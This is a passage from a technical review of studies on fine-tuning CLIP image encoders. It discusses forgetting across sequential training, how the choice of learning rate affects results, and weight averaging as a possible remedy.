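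Li and colleagues also trained a model on five subjects in sequence, from remote sensing to finance, without revisiting old data. After the last subject, the fully fine-tuned model still scored 79.1% on remote sensing, compared with 32.3% for the untrained model. Several methods designed for continual learning scored lower, between 21% and 66%.

The study is limited as evidence about image encoders because Li and colleagues scored the whole vision-language model and did not test the encoder's embeddings separately. The largest losses came from training the language model.

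### Experiments with a single learning rate

These results weaken any general claim about fine-tuning that rests on one training recipe. Fifty and colleagues compared frozen CLIP with CLIP trained at only one peak learning rate, 0.00001. The comparison also favours freezing, because a poorly chosen learning rate can ruin the trained version, while frozen ProtoNet has no learning rate to choose. A rate of zero would give exactly the frozen encoder, so the useful question is whether any rate above zero keeps the gains on data similar to ImageNet without the losses on birds and aircraft.

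The learning rate of 0.00001 also did a lot of damage in Li and colleagues' study, but a rate's effect depends on the model and training method. Hu and colleagues trained CLIP with ProtoNet at a rate five times higher and improved its accuracy on birds and aircraft. A low rate does not always prevent damage either, since Hwang and colleagues' CLIP encoders collapsed even at a much smaller one.

Tuning the learning rate in the usual way might not have helped, because researchers normally choose the rate with the best accuracy on held-out images like the training images. Li and colleagues' high rate scored 0.2 points above their low rate on that measure, so the usual procedure would have chosen it even though it lost 34 points elsewhere. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues saw the same problem with block expansion, where a high rate barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 but could lower accuracy on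 ImageNet by about 10%. Detecting this requires a second validation set of images unlike the training data.

Studies that tuned the learning rate still found that full fine-tuning can do harm. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning scored 5.8 points lower than linear probing on shifted images, even when they used those same images to choose the learning rate and stopping point.

ProtoNet has no separate head, so methods that train the head first or train it faster don't apply. LoRA, a penalty on movement, a lower learning rate and weight averaging would still apply. Averaging is the easiest to try because it needs only the original CLIP and the encoder that Fifty and colleagues had already trained. If a weighted average of the two kept most of the gain on everyday objects and recovered the accuracy on birds and aircraft, the losses would be due to how far that training run moved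 the encoder, rather than an unavoidable result of training it.
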